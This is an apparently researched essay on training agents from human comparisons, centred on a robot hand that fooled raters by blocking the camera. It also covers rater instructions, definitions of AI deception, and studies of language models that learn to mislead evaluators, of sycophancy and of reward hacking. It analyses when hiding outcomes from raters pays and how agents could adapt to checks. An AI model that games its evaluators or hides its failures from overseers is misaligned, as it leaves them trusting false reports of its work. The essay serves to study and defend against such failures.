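Under the rule about witnessing, an unseen outcome is worth about as much as nothing happening. Suppose a visible success counts as 1, a visible failure as −1 and an unseen outcome as 0. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts averages −0.4 in plain view, so it does better by staying out of sight until it can succeed more than half the time. Harsher penalties for visible failure make hiding more attractive. In the Atari instructions, being shot is "very bad" and shooting an enemy is only "good". If a visible failure counts as −3, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time before it scores better in view than out of sight.

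The rule for clips that may contain a frame of the agent dying is the only one in which doubt counts against the agent. Rating a clip as average when it begins after the death is more generous, but the agent can't easily exploit this. The system chooses where clips begin and end, so the agent can't arrange to die between two of them, and other clips will include the death. A robot hand, by contrast, can stay between the camera and the object in every clip.

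These rules might not have kept the hovering hand from fooling raters. The raters presumably believed they had witnessed a grasp, so they could have followed the rule about witnessing and still picked the wrong clip. The rule would have needed to define what counts as witnessing a grasp, for instance that the object moves when the hand does.

### The Ant and the order of criteria

Instructions can also improve on a reward formula. For Ant, a simulated robot that has to move to the right, Christiano and colleagues told raters to look first at which robot was standing upright. If neither was, raters compared the heights of the robots' centres, and they used speed to the right only to break ties. The agent trained on these comparisons did significantly better than agents trained by the simulated rater, even though the researchers scored all of them with the task's own reward.

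They suggest that the preference for standing upright shaped the reward by rewarding a useful step toward the goal. The task's own formula also contained a bonus for staying upright, but this simple bonus was less useful than the raters' judgment. The evidence is thin, because there was only one run with human raters, which could have been lucky, while the results for the simulated rater were averages of five runs.

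Telling raters to look for a robot standing upright was safe because a robot that looks upright from the side nearly always is. Telling them to look for an intermediate step can backfire when that step is easier to imitate. If raters of a grasping robot look first for a hand close to the object, they help an untrained agent learn to move its hand there, but they also reward it for hovering without grasping.

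Ranked criteria of this kind are still in use. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for a task in which a robot arm turns a dial. Raters first picked the clip in which the arm reached the dial more accurately. If the clips were equal on that, they compared whether the gripper was closed appropriately, and then how close the arm was to the target position. None of the criteria covered whether the dial had turned. A clip in which the arm only appeared to reach the dial could win on the first criterion, and the rater would not go on to the others. The prompt for a hammering task was better in this respect, because its first criterion included whether the robot had properly hit the nail.

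### What happens to "can't tell"

Discarding a pair when the rater answers "can't tell" can favour an agent that hides what it did, even though the rater expressed no preference. In an invented example, raters compare 100 pairs of clips, each with one clip that hides the outcome and one that shows a failure. They choose the hidden outcome 45 times, the visible failure 15 times and "can't tell" 40 times. The table shows the hidden outcome's share of the comparisons under three ways of treating the 40 "can't tell" answers, and the gap in reward that the plain Bradley–Terry formula would fit to each share.

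| Treatment of the 40 "can't tells" | Share for the hidden outcome | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 1.10 |
| Count them as ties | 65% | 0.62 |
| Count them against the hidden outcome | 45% | −0.20 |

In 2017 the system dropped "can't tell" answers. The hidden outcome would then get 75% whether raters pressed "can't tell" 40 times or 400, because only the 60 definite answers count. Those answers come disproportionately from raters who thought they could see what had happened, and in pairs like these many of them were fooled. Raters who admit doubt more often therefore have less influence on the result.

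Counting the 40 as ties reduces the hidden outcome's advantage but doesn't remove it. It falls behind only if researchers credit it with fewer than 5 of the 40, so a compromise between the last two rows would probably still reward hiding.

A serious drawback of counting every "can't tell" against the hidden outcome is that it also punishes honest behaviour that happens to be hidden. Even if the robot finished the task in 70 of the 100 hidden clips and its hand merely blocked the view, the predictor would still rank these clips below visible failures. The agent may learn to waste effort on showing its work where it can, which is the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe. If it can't show its work, as when a peg disappears into a hole, it may learn to avoid the task.

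The Atari instructions also asked raters to choose "can't tell" only if they were truly confused. If 20 of the 40 doubtful raters had guessed at random instead, the hidden outcome would have won 55 of 80 comparisons, or 69%, slightly less than 75%. But the researchers would have lost half their record of how often people were unsure. A rising number of "can't tells" during training could be an early sign that an agent is moving out of view. Christiano and colleagues don't report how often raters used the button.

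Skipping forty pairs in a hundred is not excessive. Mu and colleagues had people compare 1.5-second clips of a simulated walking robot and skip unclear pairs. The raters gave a preference on only 53% of the pairs chosen by an older method and 63% of those chosen by the researchers' own method, which learns from skipped pairs which clips people find hard to tell apart and then selects easier ones. The raters were the researchers themselves, so they knew the task well. Even so, when they felt able to judge a pair, their preference agreed with the true reward only 67% of the time with the older method, compared with 87% with the new one.

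The new method is meant for clips that are too similar to compare, and it saves time on those. But if raters kept skipping clips in which the hand hid the outcome, the method would send them fewer such clips, although these need checking most. It would keep sending clips that fooled raters into a confident answer.

Some studies give raters no way to express doubt. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared pairs of robot videos and had to choose one from each pair. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward learned from such data inaccurately reflects how strongly people prefer one option, because the data record reluctant and eager choices the same way. That paper studies comparisons of chatbot answers, but the argument also applies to videos.

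In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers were asked to avoid calling clips equal, and the screen showed each clip's true return to help with close calls. In comparisons like those the paper illustrates, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The volunteers did nothing wrong, since the return was only a tiebreaker. But anyone who plans to show a sensor reading next to a video should also tell raters when the reading should override what they see.

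Experiments with simulated raters are little help with this problem. A program that reads the true reward doesn't need instructions about what it can't see. *RENEW* (2026), which used comparisons to train models that predict how a simulated puzzle will change, found only small and inconsistent differences between dropping ties and counting them as halves. But its simulated rater declared a tie only when two predictions were exactly equally accurate, so neither treatment could favour the worse option much. The simulated raters in *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for preference-based learning, can skip a pair, but they do so when both clips score badly, not when an outcome is out of sight. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), research on robots still compares two clips but has moved from human judges towards simulated and learned ones.

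### Training raters and rewording the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiments on changing how people compare clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices follow either summed reward or regret, whereas Knox and colleagues had earlier looked for a formula that fits people's choices better.

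Participants first learned a delivery game by steering a vehicle around a grid, where each kind of object or terrain had a known value. They then compared pairs of routes. In one experiment, the screen displayed the summed reward or the regret of each route. Displaying these values is impractical outside the laboratory because it requires knowing the true reward in advance. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and let them practise with feedback. In a variant, people learned the calculation in the delivery game and then rated routes in a different game with a spaceship. In the last experiment, the researchers changed only the question on the screen.

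The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly towards the intended formula, compared with a control group.

| Change | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then rate a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes | No |

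In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards summed reward, an effect significant at the 5% level. That wording is close to the 2017 request to choose the clip in which better things happen. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage people to choose by regret, but the shift was too small to be significant.

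Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers wanted them to judge each path by where the vehicle ended up as well as what it earned. Their choices didn't move significantly towards that standard, but they did move significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of decisions. Researchers who rewrite a question for raters should therefore test its effect before collecting thousands of answers.

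Training raters also had problems. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and those participants did report more difficulty concentrating than the group trained on summed reward. People trained to use summed reward in the delivery game followed that formula more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their answers led to good policies less often.

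All of these experiments measured how well people's choices fitted a formula and how good the resulting policies were, not how well people resisted a misleading clip. The participants knew the value of everything on the grid and could see the vehicle's whole route, and the researchers excluded answers of "can't tell". The results show that ten people can learn a fairly demanding rule and apply it to 50 pairs. The experiments didn't test whether people could learn to look for a gap behind a robot's fingers and keep looking after several hundred clips.

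### Telling raters what the agent can do

A rater who knows that a robot has never lifted anything should be slower to believe an apparent grasp. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether beliefs about an agent's abilities change people's choices. After removing people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, they analysed 138 of the 259 people they had recruited, 46 in each of three groups.

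Before rating, one group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car followed the same route for the same time, but drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The faster driving was legal and went well, but would be dangerous for a less capable car.

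The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash leans more towards caution is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other does. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

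A single video can change how people rate clips, and raters seem to judge what a learning agent might do next as well as what it does in the clip. But every clip they rated showed legal driving, and none made a failure look like a success. The study measured a shift in preference and did not test whether suspicion helps people catch a trick.

In a separate simulation with no human raters, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent made random moves near a cliff and how often the labelling program assumed it would. Policies usually did best when the assumption was close to the truth. When the agent moved at random half the time, the correct assumption gave an average return of −7.36, while assuming a faultless agent gave −8.45. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming a faultless agent gave 3.11 and the correct assumption only 1.47.

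The researchers recommend showing raters typical, unselected behaviour of the current policy and repeating this as training goes on. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which someone selects flattering examples to steer the answers. The advice is sensible for a clumsy driver, because the crashes are visible, but it could make matters worse for the robot hand. A typical sample filmed by the usual camera would show one apparent grasp after another, and raters would become more confident that the robot could grasp. The sample would have to come from a camera that shows whether the hand is holding anything. Even then, raters who doubted every apparent grasp would discount the real ones too, so a hand that only hovers could still be rated above one that grasps.

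### Interfaces that guide the rater

Most raters get far less training than the people in these experiments, so Lyu and colleagues built help into the labelling screen. Their interviews suggested that people make up their criteria as they go along. One participant began by marking the robot down whenever it knocked a can over, because he assumed it couldn't then pick the can up. Later he saw it pick up a fallen can and changed the priority he gave collisions, so his early and late answers followed different rules.

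The new interface begins with pairs that differ widely, so that raters see the range of behaviour before they settle on criteria. On a seven-point scale, the 21 people who used it rated the ease of establishing criteria 5.62 on average, compared with 4.67 for the 21 who used the plain screen. Of the people with the plain screen, 18 said they hadn't considered power use and 14 said they hadn't considered contact force, neither of which is visible in a video. Eight had overlooked the orientation of the can and gripper, which is visible. Instructions could have drawn raters' attention to the orientation, but raters would have needed extra data to judge the force.

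Lyu and colleagues measured consistency, and the new interface also encourages it. Raters who give the same answer to a repeated pair see praise for being "careful and thorough". Those whose answers differ see a suggestion to take a break and a reminder to stay attentive. A rater fooled twice by the same hovering hand would therefore be praised, while one who noticed the trick the second time would get the reminder. Participants' confidence in their labels didn't differ significantly between the two screens, although their consistency did, so confidence is a poor guide too.

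A more recent study, *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), used written criteria. Ten people compared robot clips by how reasonable the behaviour was, how stable, safe and repeatable the movement was, and how suitable the clip was as training data. As in the earlier experiment, raters saw only successful attempts, so the criteria only had to separate better successes from worse ones.

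### Asking for something the clip can show

If a real grasp and a hovering hand produce the same video, raters will reward both under lenient instructions and penalize both under strict ones. No wording can make raters prefer the real grasp, because the video doesn't show the difference.

Instructions can direct raters to a visible event that the robot can't easily produce without doing the task. Raters of the grasping robot could have been told to count a grasp only when the object leaves the table with the hand. Say a weak grasper holds the object in 20% of its attempts and visibly lifts it in three quarters of those. It would earn credit in 15% of its attempts, while a robot that only hovers its hand near the object would earn none. Training would then favour the robot that sometimes grasps, even though raters would miss a quarter of its successes.

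As with longer clips, this works only if the robot has to lift the object and the video shows the lift. If the task ends with the grasp, raters who follow the strict rule will give no credit for any attempt, and the agent will learn nothing about grasping from them.

Instructing raters also requires someone to anticipate the problem before rating starts. Christiano and colleagues knew that a cart could roll off the screen and wrote a rule for it. The hovering hand seems to have come as a surprise, and OpenAI reported fixing it by drawing white lines in the picture rather than by changing the instructions. Raters would still have had to know what the lines meant and that a grasp shouldn't count if the lines showed the hand was in front of the object.

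## Whether fooling a rater counts as deception

OpenAI wrote that agents can learn to "trick the evaluators", which could mean two things. The agent may have put its hand between the camera and the object in order to mislead someone, or training may have rewarded a position that happened to look good. If the camera angle changed, an agent that set out to mislead might move its hand to block the new view, while one that had only learned a well-rewarded position would stay where it was, even if it no longer looked good.

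Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains. Deception doesn't require words, since an athlete can deceive an opponent with a feint. But misleading someone by accident doesn't count, so on this view a robot hand could deceive a rater only if it can intend something.

### Three definitions

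Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid the question of intention by defining deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Under this definition, an AI system needs no beliefs or goals of its own, but it must produce false beliefs in a regular pattern that promotes some outcome connected with its training or functioning. Their examples include the robot hand, where they note that the agent didn't have to be aware of the evaluator, and language models that repeat popular misconceptions because they learned to imitate human text.

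*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves out intent, on the grounds that nobody knows how useful it is to attribute intentions to language models. It borrows its approach from animal research, where the same difficulty arises.

A stricter definition comes from Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate its conditions. An agent deceives someone about a claim if

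- the agent intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other falsely believes the claim, and
- the agent doesn't believe it.

Belief and intention both have behavioural definitions here. People believe a claim if they act as though they had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had they observed it to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it prefers one policy to another because of that outcome, and so would no longer mind switching if the outcome were guaranteed.

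Their example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9, and only the army knows whether it is. It gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack and 1 point for doing what suits it, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The enemy attacks only armies that retreat, so a weak army gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3. It defends to prevent an attack, so it deceives the enemy about its strength.

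Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent on this game by simple trial and error. Without a safeguard it learned the bluff, and their test classified the result as deceptive, although nothing in the set-up required the agent to model the enemy's mind. This kind of intention requires much less than the everyday kind, and the condition on the agent's own belief is also weaker. In the ordinary understanding of deception, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) summarises from earlier research, deceivers know that what they convey is false. Ward's definition requires only that they don't believe it, and an agent with no notion of grasping doesn't believe that it has grasped anything.

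Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent score than under a reference policy. These two conditions are a mathematical version of Park and colleagues' wording, and Lang and colleagues make no claim about minds. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors deliberately left out the agent's internal processes and had in mind deception learned by trial and error.

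### Four cases

The definitions agree about an agent that knowingly exploits the camera and succeeds, but they come apart in the other three cases.

| Case | Park and colleagues | Ward's definition | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hovering hand | Deception | Depends on whether training is part of the agent | Deceptive inflation relative to a weak grasper |
| One lucky overlap that training never reinforced | Not deception | Not deception | Deceptive inflation only relative to a very poor reference |
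| A policy that hides bad luck | Deception | Depends on whether training is part of the agent | Deceptive inflation |
| An agent that uses the camera's position to fool raters | Deception | Deception | Deceptive inflation if it looks better than the reference |

Raters who were fooled by the hovering hand chose as though they had seen a real grasp, so they had a false belief in Ward's sense. The policy presumably hovered whether or not the fingers held anything, so it didn't believe that it had grasped the object. Deception also requires intention. If raters had approved of every clip equally, nothing would have led training to favour hovering, so for the training process as a whole, approval is the reason for the behaviour. Approval isn't the finished policy's reason, because that policy would go on hovering if everyone stopped rating it. Sahbane and colleagues count something as an agent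 only if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A policy that no longer learns might not qualify, in which case it has no intentions.

Park and colleagues' definition clearly covers the hand, but it may cover too much. Lang and colleagues describe a policy that looks better than it is but is still the best available. Suppose outcomes worth 10 and 6 look the same to raters, and attempts at the better one fail 80% of the time and yield nothing. Those attempts are worth 2 on average, so the agent should aim for the 6 every time. Raters who think the two outcomes are equally likely will value its work at 8. They systematically overrate it, and the agent benefits, but no other policy would serve them better. Deceptive inflation relative to the best policy excludes this case, because this policy is the best one and can't exceed itself.

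Suppose an untrained hand covers the object once in 1,000 attempts and visibly misses the rest of the time. A rater who sees that one clip is fooled by coincidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the same point with a system that flips two coins. One decides whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it says it will trade and conceal this, but the concealment was not selected for its effect on anyone.

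The definition of deceptive inflation gives an odd result here. If the rater is 70% sure of a grasp when the hand covers the object, the untrained hand's average overestimation error and apparent score are both 0.0007. A motionless hand scores 0 on both, so the untrained hand, which only flails, counts as deceptively inflating its performance relative to the motionless one. Emmons discussed a similar case with Filan, in which a robot opens a refrigerator door and its confused owner concludes that it has cleaned the house. Emmons answered that the definition best matches intuition for policies produced by optimisation, which would favour opening the door only if that won approval. This is a good answer, but the formal definition has no condition about how the policy arose.

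The hovering probably began with chance overlaps like this one, which raters then rewarded. Park and colleagues do not say when a coincidence becomes systematic, so their definition does not identify a particular comparison at which the deception began.

Lang and colleagues construct a task in which the agent hides a bad start it had no control over. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each run starts at random in a bad place worth −10 points or a good place worth 2, and the rater can't tell them apart. From the bad place, the agent can finish immediately or first pass through the good place and collect its 2 points. Passing through takes an extra step, which reveals the bad start to the rater.

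| Route from the bad place | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Pass through the good place | −8 | −8 |
| Finish immediately | −10 | −4 |

The rater thinks both starts are equally likely, so the −4 is the average of −10 and 2. Training favours finishing immediately, even though this actually loses 2 points.

This may still count as deception even though the agent didn't cause the bad start. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that under Ward's definition an agent can't intentionally cause what it can't influence, but the agent does influence what the rater finds out. The rater's belief is harder to classify. Comparing the two routes, she picks the quick finish, just as she would if she had seen a good start. If she had seen the bad start, she would have picked the longer route. By the behavioural test, she therefore believes that the run started well,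 even though she considers a good start no more likely than not.

An agent that works out the camera's line of sight and puts its hand there so that the rater will see a grasp would be the clearest case of deception, but deceptive inflation can't distinguish it from the original robot. If both robots hover equally often and fool raters equally well, all their scores are identical. If the rater isn't fooled, none of the three definitions applies, although most people would say that the agent had tried to deceive.

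An agent isn't deceptive just because its behavior depends on the camera's position. A robot that turns each object towards the lens after grasping it also depends on that position, but it leaves the rater better informed.

### Whether the difference matters

The hand arguably didn't deceive anyone, because nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the agent represented a rater or a camera, and the raters' choices are enough to explain what it did. Such behaviour can arise by accident in a system with no model of people and no concept of deception.

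Park and colleagues accept this description of the hand but still call its behavior deception. They write that debates about definitions "will provide little comfort" if AI systems keep spreading false beliefs. A fooled rater gives the same wrong answer whatever the agent intended, and the reward predictor learns the same wrong reward from that answer.

The remedy may be similar too, based on two methods that Sahbane and colleagues tested. One removes the agent's influence on the other player's decision during training. This worked in the war game, but the agent learned nothing in a second game, where it could earn points only by influencing the other player. An agent trained on human approval likewise earns reward only by influencing the rater. The other method checks each new policy for deception and rejects any it finds deceptive. This worked in both games, but the check has to determine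 whether the agent's claim is true. For the robot, someone would have to find out whether the hand was holding the object, which is also what the raters needed to know.

Intention does affect how long a repair lasts. If the hand has only learned a position, a spot check from an unfamiliar angle will expose it, and will keep exposing it until further training teaches it something else. An agent that takes account of the camera could adjust to the new angle immediately if it knew about the check. Researchers would then have to keep the check secret or measure contact directly.

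Shkolnikov concludes that the broad definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system misled someone. That seems right for the robot hand, which deceived its raters in the sense used by Park and colleagues, though there is no evidence that it did so in the everyday sense. Still, the hand differs from the coins in that training kept its behaviour because it won approval.

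### Moving the camera

Researchers could test for intention by freezing the policy and moving the camera. Otherwise, further training would move even a hand whose policy doesn't represent the camera towards whatever looked good from the new angle.

Suppose the hand hovers 40 cm in front of a ball, on the line to the camera, and the researchers move the camera a quarter of the way round the ball. To cover the ball again at the same distance, the hand would have to move about 57 cm. If it does, the policy is using information about the camera, whereas if it stays put, the policy has learned a position. Moving the ball would be a weaker test, since a policy that had learned to keep the hand on one side of the ball would follow it without using any information about the camera.

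The policy must have information about the camera's position. Otherwise, if the hand stays put when the camera moves, that shows only that the policy couldn't detect the change. If the policy receives the position as a number, the researchers could also change the number without moving the camera. If the hand then goes where the new number indicates, the policy is relying on that number.

Even a hand that follows the camera might not be trying to mislead anyone. If the camera moved during training, trial and error could have produced the rule "stay between the camera and the ball", which involves no idea of a person watching. Shkolnikov proposes a more demanding test for language models, which is whether the preference for a misleading answer changes with the advantage of misleading the recipient. To apply this test to the robot, experimenters would leave the camera where it is and vary what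 the rater knows. In some trials, the agent would receive a signal that the rater can also read a contact sensor, so hovering no longer helps. An agent that hovers only when the rater depends on the picture is responding to what the rater knows.

The signal would already have to mean something to the agent. If the signal had been part of training, the agent could have learned this response by trial and error too. Shkolnikov warns that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism doesn't show that the strategy originated in the system.

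Researchers could also examine what the agent represents internally. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that deception requires misleading another while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts, and it advises caution with terms that imply mental states where experiments can't establish both. Finding an accurate representation in the robot's network would be weak evidence if the network received the positions of the hand and the ball as inputs. The researchers would have to alter the representation, for instance so that it indicated a real grasp, and see whether the hand still hovered. OpenAI reported no such experiment, and no test with a moved camera.

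## What the robot hand shows about training on human approval

People often cite the robot hand as a warning about training any AI system on human approval, chatbots included. The argument behind the warning has four premises:

1. Training rewards whatever raters approve of.
2. Some failures look as good to raters as success does.
3. Those failures are easier to learn than the task.
4. Nobody notices in time to correct them.

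If all four hold, training produces the appearance of success.

The method makes the first premise true, because the reward predictor learns only from raters' choices. The 2017 case directly supports the claim that some failures look like success, though it is only one example. It is weaker evidence about which behaviour was easier to learn. The robot ended up hovering, which suggests that hovering was easier to find than a real grasp, but OpenAI published no figures that would show whether it was.

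OpenAI's researchers caught the robot hand's trick and reported fixing it, although the raters apparently kept approving. This counts against the claim that nobody notices such tricks. But the case can't show how often they go unnoticed, because a trick can be published only if someone has noticed it.

### How hard it is to check work

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), argues that raters make systematic errors and that a system can learn to predict these errors bit by bit, long before it has a full model of the rater. His classic example is the robot hand. He also thinks more capable systems exploit such errors more, but he based this on what people who had trained chatbots told him.

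Published evidence on that last claim is mixed. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot training, cites work from 2022 in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the size of the trained model made little difference to how badly it over-optimised a learned reward.

Sam Marks, who was then new to the subject, replied that the outcome depends on the relative difficulty of fooling people, doing the task and checking the result, and on how a system generalises from its training. He read Wentworth as thinking that fooling people is so much easier than doing the task that the other factors hardly matter, and he doubted that it was so clear-cut. He expected AI systems to try to deceive people long before they were good at it. People would catch the clumsy attempts and mark them down, and the systems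 might then learn not to deceive, though he thought it also plausible that they wouldn't.

The robot hand fits that expectation badly, because a crude agent fooled its raters with one simple movement.

Wentworth also debated the question with Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper. According to Marks, they narrowed their disagreement to Wentworth's claim that evaluating work is no easier than producing it until the evaluator is almost perfect. Christiano is more hopeful about evaluation. He accepts that people make mistakes when they evaluate AI systems, but he wants to improve their evaluations, for instance with help from other AI systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that the early work on human feedback did good overall.

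A little arithmetic shows when an evaluator has to be almost perfect. Suppose an agent can do a task in a share g of its attempts, and can produce a convincing fake in a share f. The rater recognises every real success and catches a share c of the fakes. Faking then earns more approval whenever

(1 − c) × f > g

The table assumes that the agent can fake success in 95% of its attempts.

| How often the agent can do the task | Share of fakes the rater must catch |
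|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 90% | 5% |

Wentworth's claim holds in the top row, where the agent can hardly do the task. In the bottom row, even a poor rater is good enough, which supports Marks's view that the answer varies from task to task. The grasping robot probably began training near the top.

The formula treats c as fixed, however, which favours an optimistic conclusion. A rater might catch 90% of hovering hands but miss all those in one position. Training would then move the hand to that position, and c would fall towards zero without any change in the rater's skill.

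### Trained from scratch or on human text

Zack M. Davis's stage dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) presents the wider dispute through a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir says that people who press a thumbs-up button will make mistakes, so training favours a system that models how it gets approval over one that adopts the goals its designers intended. Simplicia replies that an image-recognition network can learn to read handwritten digits even when noisy labels outnumber correct ones twenty to one, provided no single wrong label is as common as the right one. She asks why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance.

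The robot hand came up in the exchange that followed, in which Wentworth wrote as Doomimir and Davis continued as Simplicia. Wentworth cautioned that he was speaking in character and wouldn't necessarily say all of it himself. He answered the point about the digits by saying that the correct label had still been the most common one. When a wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Raters who consistently prefer a hovering hand to an obvious miss are a more extreme case, because their most common answer is the wrong one.

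Simplicia thinks it matters that the hand learned by reinforcement learning from scratch, with raters' approval as its only guide. She would be very nervous about powerful AI systems built that way alone. Language models, by contrast, get most of their abilities from predicting human text, and training on approval then adjusts them a little. Developers commonly penalize the model for drifting from its original version, and they measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

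Doomimir's side replies that staying close to human text doesn't make a model safe, because human text contains plenty of tricks, threats and empty promises. The size of the penalty supports this. If a behaviour makes up a share p of the original model's output, a model that always produces it has a divergence of at least ln(1/p). That minimum is 13.8 for a behaviour that occurs once in a million outputs, but only 2.3 for one that occurs once in ten. The penalty therefore strongly discourages bizarre behaviour but does much less to prevent confident, wrong answers, which people often write.

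Davis's evidence for the penalty was an OpenAI experiment from 2020 on summarising text. As the researchers weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly observed that developers couldn't run this kind of training on chatbots for long, because the chatbot soon learned to game the reward model (quoted in Willison, 2024).

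Wentworth objected that the summary experiment used human ratings as its final measure, so it couldn't show where the ratings were wrong. A proper test needs a measure better than the labels used in training. He pointed to OpenAI's experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers while the researchers withheld the true answers. By his rough estimate for the language tasks, the strong model was wrong 34% of the time, and 28 of those 34 percentage points came from copying the weaker model's mistakes. But the same experiments count against his view that better learners exploit errors more, since strong models trained with more computing power copied fewer of the mistakes.

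*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) met Wentworth's requirement with human raters. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions or its computer programs, then checked the verdicts against the correct answers. Training on approval made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models were small by current standards, but they had first been trained on human text, so such training doesn't prevent the problem.

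Later work identified conditions under which training has this effect. In the *RLHS* experiments of 2025, training on ratings given after raters had seen an answer's consequences did less harm than training on immediate reactions. Shapira and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. They found that mild optimisation makes sycophantic answers more common exactly when their average reward is above the average for all the model's answers. They confirmed the direction of this effect by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Luo and colleagues built on this work by testing the same condition on robots with full training.

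### Failures that grow along with success

The robot in the main experiment had to open the middle drawer. Unlike the 2017 hand, which started from scratch, its policy had already learned from examples. Luo and colleagues then trained it on scores from Robometer, an AI model that uses eight frames of an attempt to estimate the probability of success. The simulator separately recorded which drawer the robot had opened. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

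| Source of the reward | Middle drawer | Upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a similar model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase in the last row is within the margin of error. The results were similar on a physical robot arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer's scores and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

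Two common checks would not have revealed this. The success rate went up, as it should. Robometer also seemed accurate, because it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieves very little, so they are easy to recognise. When the failure is an opened upper drawer, the figure drops to 54%, which is close to guessing.

A type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace, which explains the result. On the drawer task, any type of outcome can replace any other. Robometer gave the original policy's successes an average of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. Both became more common because these scores were well above the 0.32 average for all attempts.

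So the general argument works with weaker premises. A failure only has to look better than the failures it replaces, not as good as success. It also doesn't have to be easier than the task, since the robot was already opening the right drawer slightly more often than the wrong one. But the conclusion is weaker too, because the robot did get better at its task.

The rule comes from the penalty for drifting away from the original policy. Let β be the strength of the penalty. The policy that best balances score against penalty satisfies

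new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early policy for the robot hand grasps the object in 1% of attempts, only appears to grasp it by blocking the camera's view in 20%, and visibly misses in 79%. Raters give 0.7 to anything that looks like a grasp and 0 to a miss, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the weight of both real and false grasps by exp(3.5), or about 33. After rescaling to a total of 100%, real grasps make up 4% of attempts, false ones 86% and misses 10%. Real grasps have become four times as common, but there are still twenty false ones for each of them. Because both get the same rating, this ratio depends only on how often each occurred at the start, which is one precise meaning of "easier to learn".

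Real training can also create behaviour that the original policy never showed, so Luo and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation. They tested it on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. The policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the red cube, and the prediction depended on which scored higher.

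Robometer tended to give higher scores when the cube came from one of the two positions. With a similar red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and right ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase. They rose from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, they used the same rule to predict no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Wrong stacks also fell to zero, again as predicted, in a third arrangement that mixed red and blue decoys.

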